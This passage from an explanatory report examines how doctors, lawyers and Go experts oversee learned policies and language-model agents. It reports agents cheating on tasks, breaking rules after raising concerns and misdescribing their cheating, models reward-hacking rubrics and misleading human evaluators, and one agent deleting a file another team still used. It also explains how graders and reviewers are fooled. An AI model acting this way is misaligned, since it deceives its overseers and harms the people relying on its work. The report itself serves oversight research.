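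Skilled people also avoid situations that an agent may get into by mistake. Competent drivers don't block slip roads, for example, so a program that learns only from their driving has no evidence of how bad that is. Comparisons can provide this evidence because the expert judges what the agent did.

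## Experts overseeing language-model agents

A language model can be an agent in the same sense as the sepsis program. Its situation is the text it has received so far, and its action is the next piece of text, which may be a command to a tool such as a search engine or a database. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at finishing tasks. A lawyer who asks such an agent to check a contract gets a fluent memo with a reason for every conclusion.

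### Reading the agent's own account

Besides the memo, the lawyer may be able to read the *reasoning text*, which the model writes while it works, and the *tool log*, which lists every command the model gave and the result. She can follow much of this without an engineer, whereas a doctor cannot do the same with a saliency map. But the model under review wrote both the memo and the reasoning text. If training rewarded it for convincing people, that training shaped both its mistakes and its explanations of them.

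A model's account of its own conduct can be poor evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises in which it defined cheating as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the task's scope. All five models it tested cheated. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The reasoning text was sometimes more revealing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out. A lawyer could understand such a passage as well as an engineer, but she would have to find it first, and a model can break a rule without mentioning it.

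### How a rubric becomes a reward

A developer can test a computer program by running it, but there is no such test for a good answer to a medical question. Many developers therefore train on a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria:

1. An expert writes criteria for a question and gives each one points, with negative points for things a good answer must avoid.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
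3. A second model, the grader, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program adds up the points and adjusts the model so that answers above the group's average become more likely.

The usual score is

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the grader thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Hiring people as graders would be too expensive. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training one small model took 300 rounds of 512 answers, or about 154,000 in total. The legal benchmark *LexRubric* (2026) puts the cost of expert scoring at about $1.50 per answer, so grading a single training run would cost about $230,000. In practice, a model often writes the grading criteria as well as applying them, so the expert may be two steps removed from the reward.

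Suppose someone writes that his father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and a doctor has written the criteria below. The first reply is "Call an ambulance now, this could be a heart attack." The second is an essay that covers everything but only says to call an ambulance near the end. The third is the same essay without the advice to call an ambulance.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Essay | Essay without ambulance |
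|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mentions a possible heart attack | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Names two other possible causes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends a later check-up | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds that only a doctor can diagnose | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The full essay scores nine points higher than the short answer but is worse, because the son has to read a page before he learns that he should call an ambulance. The average score is 0.72, so training makes the full essay more likely and the other two less likely. The short answer scores lowest, below even the essay that leaves out the ambulance. Each criterion is sensible by itself, and the grader has made no mistakes.

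### Medical answers that score higher and get worse

Something similar happened in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with physicians' criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. The model's score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on by consensus fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These consensus criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

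After training, the model's answers were four times as long. One answer first advised calling 911 after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

To find out what affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalised it.

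Cutting the answers by 42% did not improve them by the physicians' criteria, so length was only a symptom. Changing how the points add up did help. The researchers group related criteria, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. In the chest-pain example, the criteria about the ambulance and the heart attack could form one group worth 11 points, and the other criteria a second group worth 9. The short answer then gets 11 points, and both essays get 9 because one delays the ambulance and the other omits it.

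Training with grouped criteria produced a score of 36.8 on the physicians' consensus criteria, compared with 26.0 for training with the ordinary rubric and 54.1 before any training. The researchers describe the drop from the untrained model's score as a trade-off, because that model gives cautious answers that leave out most of what the detailed criteria require. A doctor might still reasonably prefer the untrained model. However, no doctor read the answers for this comparison. A model called DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the physicians' criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second model also compared medical answers without seeing any rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the ordinary rubric, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only about two-thirds of pairs.

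### Grader mistakes and missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished a grader that wrongly says a criterion is met from a rubric that leaves something out. To measure grader mistakes, they looked at the points a model had gained since the previous check and had three stronger models grade the same answers:

share of wrong points = newly gained points that all three reject ÷ all newly gained points

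During medical training with a weak grader, the share of apparent progress that was false rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common grading mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

That finding makes grouped criteria less attractive. If an expert writes "explains the risk and says when to seek help" as one criterion, a weak grader may give full points to a response that does only one of these. Splitting it into two criteria makes each easier to grade, but the model can then earn points for the easier one and skip the other.

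A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After a model had medical training with the strong grader, the three reference models preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

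Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the points in their rubrics were for including something, and about 9% were for avoiding something or being correct. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares were 76% and 23%. A doctor can list what a good answer contains in a few minutes, but she can't list every way an answer can mislead. The building managers had the same trouble listing every unacceptable state of a cooling plant. The "reference" graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were all models, although they agreed with human experts about as much as experts agree with each other.

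Other methods change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that a fixed template for answers is rewarded less reliably, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies criteria to an agent's whole run, including its tool use, and removes each criterion once the agent meets it consistently. A model writes these criteria based on recent runs. Removing them makes training more efficient, but a doctor would probably want to keep "mentions the ambulance first" even after the agent does so consistently, in case it stops once it is no longer rewarded for it.

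### How far experts agree on a criterion

Graders can be only as consistent as the experts they imitate. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) covers 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Overall, they said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree in 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians disagreed nearly two-thirds as often as chance would predict.

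Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest and most lenient ones would hardly reduce disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split over borderline ones. This complicates training, because a model's answers to the same question are often similar in quality, and the reward depends on the differences between them.

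Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement slightly by describing cases more fully, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of it.

Researchers often report agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

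kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than guessing and 1 when it is perfect. The HealthBench figures above give a kappa of roughly 0.36. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts who graded answers to 101 professional tasks reached 0.59, and the best model graders agreed with the experts about equally well.

Finance graders did much better in *FrontierFinance* (2026), where their scores correlated at 0.965 with a lead expert's. Correlations between total scores are usually higher than kappas for single criteria, because disagreements partly cancel out in a total. The graders' few disagreements were mostly about whether somebody else could check and maintain the agent's financial model, and rarely about its numbers, which probably take less professional judgement to grade. Rubrics also helped a model grader, whose correlation with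 human experts was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it.

Experts can agree on a rubric that measures the wrong thing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write three versions of the work for each of 30 legal tasks, each intended to be of a different quality. Practising attorneys then either scored the versions with rubrics that other legal experts had written or chose the better of two versions. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.15 for rubric scores and 0.91 for comparisons, which also took less than half as long.

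Most of that accuracy came from pooling about 50 comparisons per task. A single comparison matched the intended order only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores. The prompts defined the intended order, so attorneys who disagreed with it may sometimes have been right. A lawyer with 30 years' experience in transactional law did check that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The result suggests that a developer with a limited budget for attorneys' time would do better to ask them which memo is better than to ask whether each memo meets 20 criteria.

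### When training on approval misled the evaluators

Overall judgements have their own weakness, which a well-known experiment with older models illustrates. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval, then tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers used 250 questions per task and knew the correct answers. They did not tell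 the evaluators whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, preferences from general chats | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

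The evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

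Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and described problems with it in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. In the reading task, the model in training received a passage cut so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The program that gave the reward never received the passage at all, so the model could improve its score only by making its answers more plausible, whether or not they were correct.

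They reran the version with general chat preferences, using the full passages, a newer model and more realistic prompts. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately imitated judges who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies also cut long texts.

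Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiment, so the error rates in the table still hold for those particular models. The criticism makes it much less likely that ordinary training, in which the model and the judge have enough information, would have the same effect. The original setup is still a useful warning for professionals who approve an agent's work without checking its sources. A law firm partner who approves memos without opening the cited cases is in much the same position as a reward program that never received the passage.

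### Experts reviewing what agents did

A hospital or law firm would want to know how many of an agent's faulty runs a professional catches from the memo and log, how many sound runs she rejects, and how long her review takes. Two projects involved people in such reviews, but neither provides all three figures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 worth of access to a language model. The papers' own authors reviewed the agents' write-ups and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One complaint was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak results as real findings.

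These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and few professionals who check an agent's work will know a case that well. They also knew that an agent had written the papers. The study included no good papers for comparison, so it has no false-alarm rate. The reviewers were experts in the task, but they were machine-learning researchers, unlike the overseers this report covers. The reviews took days, so the study covered only two papers. Its main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest.

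Some faults were visible only in the logs, so a reviewer who saw only the finished paper could not have found them. The agents had ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and had stopped with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

When NIST, the US standards institute, looked for cheating in old test runs, a program searched the transcripts, and people then confirmed every successful case of cheating that NIST reported. This protects against false alarms, but the reviewers couldn't catch cheating in runs that the program never flagged. The results therefore don't show what share of the cheating people would catch themselves. Dividing the work this way may still be sensible, because nobody can read thousands of transcripts.

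### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

An expert who finds a suspicious step in a log may be wrong about whether it caused the failure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether the step caused the failure by changing it and running the agent again. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels. A typical failed run has about 60 steps.

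The diagnoser reads the whole run, learns that it failed but not why, and names one step and a replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the same agent continue five times. The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the program also restarts it five times with its original action. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

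In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email at step 43. Several diagnosers rewrote the email. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, up from one out of five with the original email, so the repair scored 80 points. Another diagnoser changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent succeeded zero times out of five with the new amount and three out of five with the old one, for a score of −60. The two changes were at nearly the same place in the log, and a reader could easily have found either diagnosis plausible.

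In their sepsis replays, Oberst and Sontag had to assume how chance would have affected a patient under another treatment. The method here does not require that assumption because the program can restore the shop exactly. However, it works only where someone can restore an earlier state, and it gives no credit for a correct diagnosis if the repair takes two actions.

The diagnosers were 13 language models, not people. The best scored an average of 51 points over 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five models also supervised runs live, without knowing which would fail. Each intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 successful ones, but the interventions raised the success rate of failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points.

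One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards and 31 when it supervised the same runs live. It often stepped in early and told the agent to read another document, but the agent could still go on to make its original mistake. This test does not show whether people have the same gap, but it would be easy to adapt for them. An experienced shop clerk could propose a replacement action, such as reading the memo about the strike before calculating refunds, without knowing how the agent learned.

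### The same reviewer with two different agents

The rate of misbehaviour varies widely among current agents, which affects how many of a reviewer's alarms are correct. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this average ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

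Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of the runs in which an agent cheated and 10% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, but they show what the difference between the two agents would mean for her:

| | Agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs | Agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her alarms that are correct | 6% | 93% |
| Share of the runs she passes that contain cheating | 0.2% | 27% |

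The expert overseeing the first agent is in the same position as the physicians on a ward where unsafe doses are rare. With the second agent, the greater danger is the work she approves, because more than a quarter of it is flawed.

She can't infer the rate from the developer's name either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often as the same company's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so an agent may cheat more or less often on a law firm's contracts. A firm could estimate its agent's rate by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of runs, including runs that looked fine. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed models, because otherwise a reviewer who had learned to trust the old agent would review the new one the same way.

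## When expert intuition about a learned policy is wrong

Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, often without being able to say how they know. An overseer of a learned policy would need a similar sense for bad decisions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust such a sense. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions worked. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out their views, on which they mostly agreed.

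### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, in which a situation calls up a similar pattern from memory. It deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next, and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions. A trader with a feeling about a share price fails the first, because any public clue would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under such conditions.

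A learned policy can be more consistent than any doctor. The AI Clinician, for example, sorts patients into 750 groups and gives the same advice for everyone in a group. But the patterns in a policy may not be the ones an expert has learned from watching people. When researchers interviewed neonatal nurses in detail, a few of the warning signs of infection they described were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse with years of sound experience on an adult ward could have misread those babies. A doctor who moves from judging colleagues to judging an agent may be in a similar position, although that is an inference from nursing.

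Feedback is the harder condition to meet. A sepsis patient's outcome is known only weeks later and depends on much besides one dose. A doctor who stops a dose also never finds out what it would have done. Suppose 90% of patients recover whether or not she intervenes. If she stops a dose for each of 100 patients, 90 recover, and each recovery seems to confirm her judgement even if all 100 doses would have been fine.

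Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked* for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands and infected the patients himself.

Professionals are also often skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Experts can't feel which parts they are worse at, because confidence depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. This is consistent with the very confident wrong answers people gave about the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents.

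The board game Go comes close to a best case for expert intuition about learned policies, because the rules never change, a game produces a clear result within hours, and anyone can study a strong program at home. Even so, Go professionals have both overrated and underrated learned policies.

### Move 37

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

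On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone beside a lone white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Fan Hui, the European champion, later said that the move "goes against all conventional teaching", as quoted by Google Arts & Culture. Professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*, but AlphaGo won the game.

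Google estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, which measures how unusual the move was rather than how good. When people play, most moves that no professional would consider are bad, but this may not hold for a program that has found good moves outside human practice.

Suppose a Go program plays an unfamiliar good move once in 500 moves and a blunder once in 10,000. A professional who objects to everything strange will object to 20 good moves for each blunder, so only about 5% of her objections will be right. If she applies the same knowledge to amateurs, who blunder often and rarely play good moves she hasn't seen, nearly all of her objections will be right.

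AlphaGo's win doesn't settle how good move 37 was. Hassabis writes that the move proved decisive about a hundred moves later. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, argues that it did not win the game, and cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo's own estimates reportedly showed a steady advantage in the closing phase, and the essay raises the question of who except AlphaGo could check the experts. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives a partial answer using a later program, KataGo, which would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. This is fairly good evidence that the move was sound, but programs that train in similar ways can share faults.

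Professionals would also be wrong to conclude that AlphaGo's strange moves were always good. In the fourth game, it answered a brilliant move by Lee with a real mistake at move 79, and lost. In the fifth, a commentator thought move 48 was a similar mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said that an early move that looked like a mistake might have been a creative new idea. After a week of watching AlphaGo, experts still couldn't reliably tell its mistakes from its good new ideas by how odd the moves looked.

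Learning how a system plays may help experts judge its moves. Fan Hui had spent five months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers. He too found move 37 odd, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. This is an anecdote from someone who worked with the team.

Chess provides somewhat better evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions. Experts can therefore learn ideas that a policy developed without human help, which should make them less likely to mistake moves based on those ideas for errors. But four of the world's best players are a small and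 unusual sample, and finding AlphaZero's good ideas is a different task from noticing its mistakes.

### A losing strategy that beat KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to defeat it. Instead of trying to play better Go, they trained an attacker whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

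1. They froze KataGo, so that it couldn't learn from its defeats.
2. The attacker played against it again and again and learned only from the attacker's side of each game.
3. When planning a move, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict the reply.
4. Once the attacker was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version of KataGo or one that searched further ahead.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. A simple restriction on passing stopped this completely, so the researchers trained a second attacker against the restricted version. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An overseer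 who relied on this estimate would have had almost no warning.

KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the ring attack. At ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

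The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs, which probably explains why years of expert use hadn't exposed the weakness. Many professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in this way. Good players had little reason to steer a game towards such positions, and training by self-play gave KataGo little incentive to do so. Both the experts and the program therefore had little experience of them.

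People had a rough idea of where Go programs were weak. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo, lists large fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern programs. But this general suspicion was much less specific than a tactic that wins nearly every game.

Once the search had found the tactic, a person could understand and use it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the same kind of attack against several other leading programs, so agreement between two Go programs is weaker evidence than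 it seems.

The best remedy for such misses is to have a program search for failures and an expert interpret them. A hospital could have a program look for simulated patients whom a sepsis agent treats especially badly, then ask doctors whether such patients could exist. The doctors wouldn't have to imagine every odd case, but they would need a simulator they could trust.

KataGo lacked a concept that people pick up easily, so an expert who studied only the concepts it had learned would not have found the gap.

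### Repairs that held until someone trained a new attacker

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, so the repair would have looked successful to anyone who retested the known fault. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

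In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first defence, an attacker and KataGo took turns improving for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced the usual type of neural network because its focus on local patterns might have caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

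| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, attacked without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with further attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack without a ring got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input marked the forbidden moves, so it had the information it needed.

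The defences made attacks harder. Another new attacker beat the program produced by the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took fairly few resources. None of the defences stopped an attacker that could adapt. Changing the network didn't remove the weakness either, so self-play training remains a likely cause.

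These results show another way experience with people misleads. To a human player the rings differ only slightly, and someone who has learned to defend against one can defend against the others. The networks did not generalize in this way. A doctor who has seen developers correct an agent's dosing for one kind of patient may assume, as she could with a trainee, that it will now handle similar patients, but she would need to see it tested on them.

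KataGo has continued to improve. Lantz (2026), in *go lives*, interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who said the most obvious ring attacks no longer work. Morse expects there are other weaknesses, but thinks many will be harder for people to understand. Given what happened to the 2023 repair, the failure of familiar attacks is only modestly reassuring.

### Reading human plans into a policy

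In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. KataGo's first move of the first game was very strange. Morse inferred from it that the organisers had switched on a mode for handicap games, in which the program plays trickier moves against a weaker opponent. Morse recalls that Shin, in an interview afterwards, said he had also inferred that KataGo would choose moves to exploit him. Shin played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight, and lost.

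The mode was apparently off. KataGo's search is slightly random, but Morse thinks it extremely unlikely that KataGo chose that move at random and has no good explanation for it. Shin had changed his strategy because of an intention he inferred from a single move.

Experts have read human qualities into these programs from the start. After AlphaGo's first win against Lee, a Korean professional compared it to a human player without the emotions, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. The Future of Life Institute reported that the commentator Michael Redmond noticed AlphaGo playing more aggressively than it had against Fan Hui five months earlier, but wasn't sure whether it had improved or adapted its style to its opponent. DeepMind had retrained the program between the two matches, which could explain the change in style without any adaptation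 to Lee.

Experts who misunderstand an agent's goal can mistake sound behaviour for carelessness. AlphaGo sometimes gave up points when it was ahead. Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 90% of the time and another to a half-point win 95% of the time, with a loss otherwise. A program that maximises its chance of winning will choose the second. A professional who judges the game by points sees it give up most of its lead. KataGo also takes the score into account, so an explanation that is right for AlphaGo's lazy-looking moves may be wrong for KataGo's.

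Morse made a related mistake while studying a game that KataGo had played against itself. He thought the program had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the program's records, which showed that its search had included the move. Morse then concluded that KataGo had allowed the move because this was the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point, but the records don't establish that this was the reason.

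People judging other learned agents have made the same mistake of inferring a plan from behaviour that was merely compatible with one. Students credited the Tug of War agent with a long-term plan it couldn't have had, and the makers of the Pong agent interpreted what was probably a fixed routine as a lure.

Experts can test the plan they think a policy is following by using it to make a prediction. Morse describes guessing that a variation will improve KataGo's estimate by half a point, trying it, and finding that the estimate drops by three points. He then revises his theory. This gives him the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. A doctor could do something similar by changing one reading in a simulated patient and predicting the policy's new dose.

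However, such practice teaches people to predict the program rather than recognise its errors. In a ring position, a player who checked with KataGo would have mistakenly concluded that nothing was wrong. To practise finding errors, people need a standard independent of the program, such as the result of the game or a known planted flaw. According to Morse, Shin sometimes identifies a KataGo recommendation as an error in his commentaries, so intensive study doesn't have to lead to deference.

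### Judging a decision by how it ended

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. The chart reviews and game experiments didn't vary whether reviewers knew the outcome, so they can't measure how much this bias affects judgements of agents. The concern that it does comes from reasoning about chance and from research on other kinds of decisions.

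An outcome is some evidence about a decision, but usually less than it feels like. Suppose that one dose saves 90% of similar patients and another saves 80%, and a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the agent gave either. If the patient dies, the probability that the agent gave the worse dose is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 67%

If the patient survives, it is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

A death should make the reviewer moderately suspicious of the dose, but a survival should hardly change her mind. If she judges the dose wrong after every death, she will be mistaken a third of the time. In contrast, the outcome favored Move 37, because AlphaGo won. If AlphaGo had lost, the commentators' first impression of the move could easily have become the accepted verdict.

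Reviewers could judge the dose before reading the rest of the chart. They should still read the ending afterwards, because it can expose errors in a simulator. The doctors who examined the lung-cancer patient's simulated recovery needed the later diagnosis to see why the prediction was absurd. Judging that prediction is different from judging whether a dose was reasonable at the time.

Knowing an outcome can also help by prompting people to look for causes. Kahneman and Klein recommend the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the group then hears them all, starting with the leader's. Kahneman and Klein cite research in which people came up with more criticisms when told that an outcome was certain.

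Before approving a sepsis agent, doctors could imagine that it had harmed patients unnoticed for a year. This might bring out worries that a junior doctor would otherwise keep to herself. The method comes from project planning, so its value for reviewing policies is an extrapolation. It also works only if someone can imagine the failure, and few people would have thought of the ring.

### Accepting advice without checking it

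In automation bias, the expert assumes that the machine has a good reason for what it does, which is close to the opposite of the first reaction to move 37. Kahneman and Klein cite experiments in which people became more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm was in charge. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Go players facing a strong program are almost certain that it has a follow-up whenever it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended. They therefore avoid fights, which is usually sensible but would let a bluff or a blunder go unpunished. Morse sees overconfidence among weaker players, who declare a move correct because KataGo agrees.

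The American physicians who received a sepsis system's real recommendations moved towards the poor ones about as readily as towards the good ones. The physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped most of the extreme doses, so bad advice is probably more dangerous when it looks ordinary.

An explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons were interpreting images, not overseeing an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

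An overall improvement can also conceal automation bias. Suppose the AI is right about 22 of the 25 scans and wrong about three, and its help raises the surgeons' accuracy from 84% to 94% on the 22 but lowers it from 72% to 42% on the three. Their overall accuracy would still rise from about 83% to 88%. These splits are invented, but the overall figures are close to the real totals. A trial therefore needs to report results separately for cases where the advice is wrong.

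Researchers can test explanations by making them wrong on purpose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with ten cases. Clinicians decided alone, then saw the system's insulin dose, and then saw the dose with an explanation. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers had shuffled the explanations so that they attributed the dose to the wrong patient features. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible case.

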